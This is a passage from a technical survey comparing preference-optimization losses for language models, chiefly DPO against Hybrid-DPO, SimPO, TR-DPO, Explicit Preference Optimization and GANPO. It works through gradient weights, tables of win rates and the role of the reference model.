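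Suppose the reference model's gap on a pair, log π_ref(y_better) − log π_ref(y_worse), is −3, and halfway through training the policy's gap has risen to −1. The policy still assigns the worse response a higher likelihood. But because its gap is 2 above the reference model's, DPO with β at 1 gives the pair a gradient weight of only 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12. Without a reference model, the weight would be 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. Yuan, Yu and colleagues call DPO's low weight on such pairs premature satisfaction.

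Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO, replaces the reference model's gap with zero whenever it is negative. (They shorten the name to HyPO, but the method is unrelated to the HyPO of Song and colleagues.) The table compares the strength of the push at β = 1:

| Reference model's gap | Policy's gap | DPO | No reference model | Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| −3 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
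| −3 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Yuan, Yu and colleagues say that Hybrid-DPO keeps the reference model where it helps to stabilise training. But in every row, and in general, Hybrid-DPO's push equals the stronger of the other two. It drops the reference model where including it would have held the policy back. It keeps the reference model where that model already ranks the pair correctly, and this moves the policy further than a loss without a reference model would. Hybrid-DPO may well improve the ranking, but it doesn't constrain the policy more tightly than DPO does.

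Reference models commonly rank pairs wrongly. Yuan, Yu and colleagues tested three reference models based on Llama 3 8B, and even the best, which was trained with SimPO, ranked about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs wrongly. However, they compared total log-probabilities, and a longer response usually has a lower total even if every token in it is likely. Some of the 45% may therefore be pairs whose preferred response is longer, and pushing hard on those pairs led to long, repetitive text in SimPO without averaging. Yuan, Yu and colleagues also warn that Hybrid-DPO could amplify labelling errors, because the reference model is sometimes right when the label is wrong.

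In their cleanest experiment, they trained the same supervised model with DPO and with Hybrid-DPO, using the settings recommended for DPO in both cases. The DPO policy ranked 55.9% of test pairs correctly, compared with 60.4% for the Hybrid-DPO policy. Hybrid-DPO's answers won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO's.

The main results show a much larger gain, 41.2% on average relative to DPO, but they also use a reference model already trained with SimPO and add a margin of 10 to the loss. In an ablation on Llama 3, removing both additions lowered the average win rate by 4.2 points, while DPO scored 8.9 points below the full method. The change to the reference gap therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. With the extra margin but an ordinary reference model, Hybrid-DPO did about as well as SimPO, with length-adjusted win rates of 29.3% and 45.3% on the two Llama models, compared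 with 30.7% and 46.0% for SimPO.

These experiments also repeat the comparison between DPO and SimPO, with two learning rates and two scaling values for each:

| Method | Mistral Base (%) | Mistral Instruct (%) | Llama 3 Base (%) | Llama 3 Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| SimPO | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| TR-DPO | 24.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 46.7 |
| Hybrid-DPO, all additions | 32.8 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 49.5 |

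SimPO beat DPO again, by 3 to 6 points. TR-DPO, which updates its reference model during training, did slightly better than SimPO on Llama and worse on Mistral. The same method could score very differently in different experiments. DPO won 22.6% on Mistral Base here and 15.1% in the experiments of Meng and colleagues, a larger gap than the one between DPO and SimPO in either set of results. Yuan, Yu and colleagues report that Hybrid-DPO kept or improved accuracy on general benchmarks relative to the other methods, which is some evidence about forgetting. Their main comparisons don't include the KL from the starting model.

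### Keeping the reference model in another form

A reference model can cause problems even on prompts where it is already ideal. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, under fairly mild conditions, a loss like DPO's can't improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor without making the policy worse on prompts where the reference model is ideal.

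For example, suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B. People prefer A 60% of the time, and the reference model already writes A 60% of the time, which Hu and colleagues would count as ideal. When β is 1, DPO multiplies the reference model's odds by the preference odds, so the policy writes A 69% of the time. At β = 0.1, it writes A 99% of the time. CPO's ranking loss with s = 1 would leave the probability at 60%, because it fits the policy's own odds to the preferences.

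Hu and colleagues keep the reference model but drop the ratio that DPO uses to define its reward. They propose losses that penalise distance from the reference model directly, and they report higher win rates than DPO and similar methods.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, add a second restraint to existing losses. They object that token probabilities are a crude measure of similarity. "Hi there", for example, is close to "Hit there" in spelling but closer to "Good morning to you" in meaning. Their method, GANPO, trains small networks to tell the policy's hidden states from the reference model's, and trains the policy to make this difficult. They found that adding GANPO to offline methods consistently improved results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and made the policies more robust to random sampling. But GANPO compares hidden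 states on the preferred and rejected responses in the dataset, so, like the KL that Meng and colleagues measured for SimPO, it isn't a direct check on the text the policy generates.
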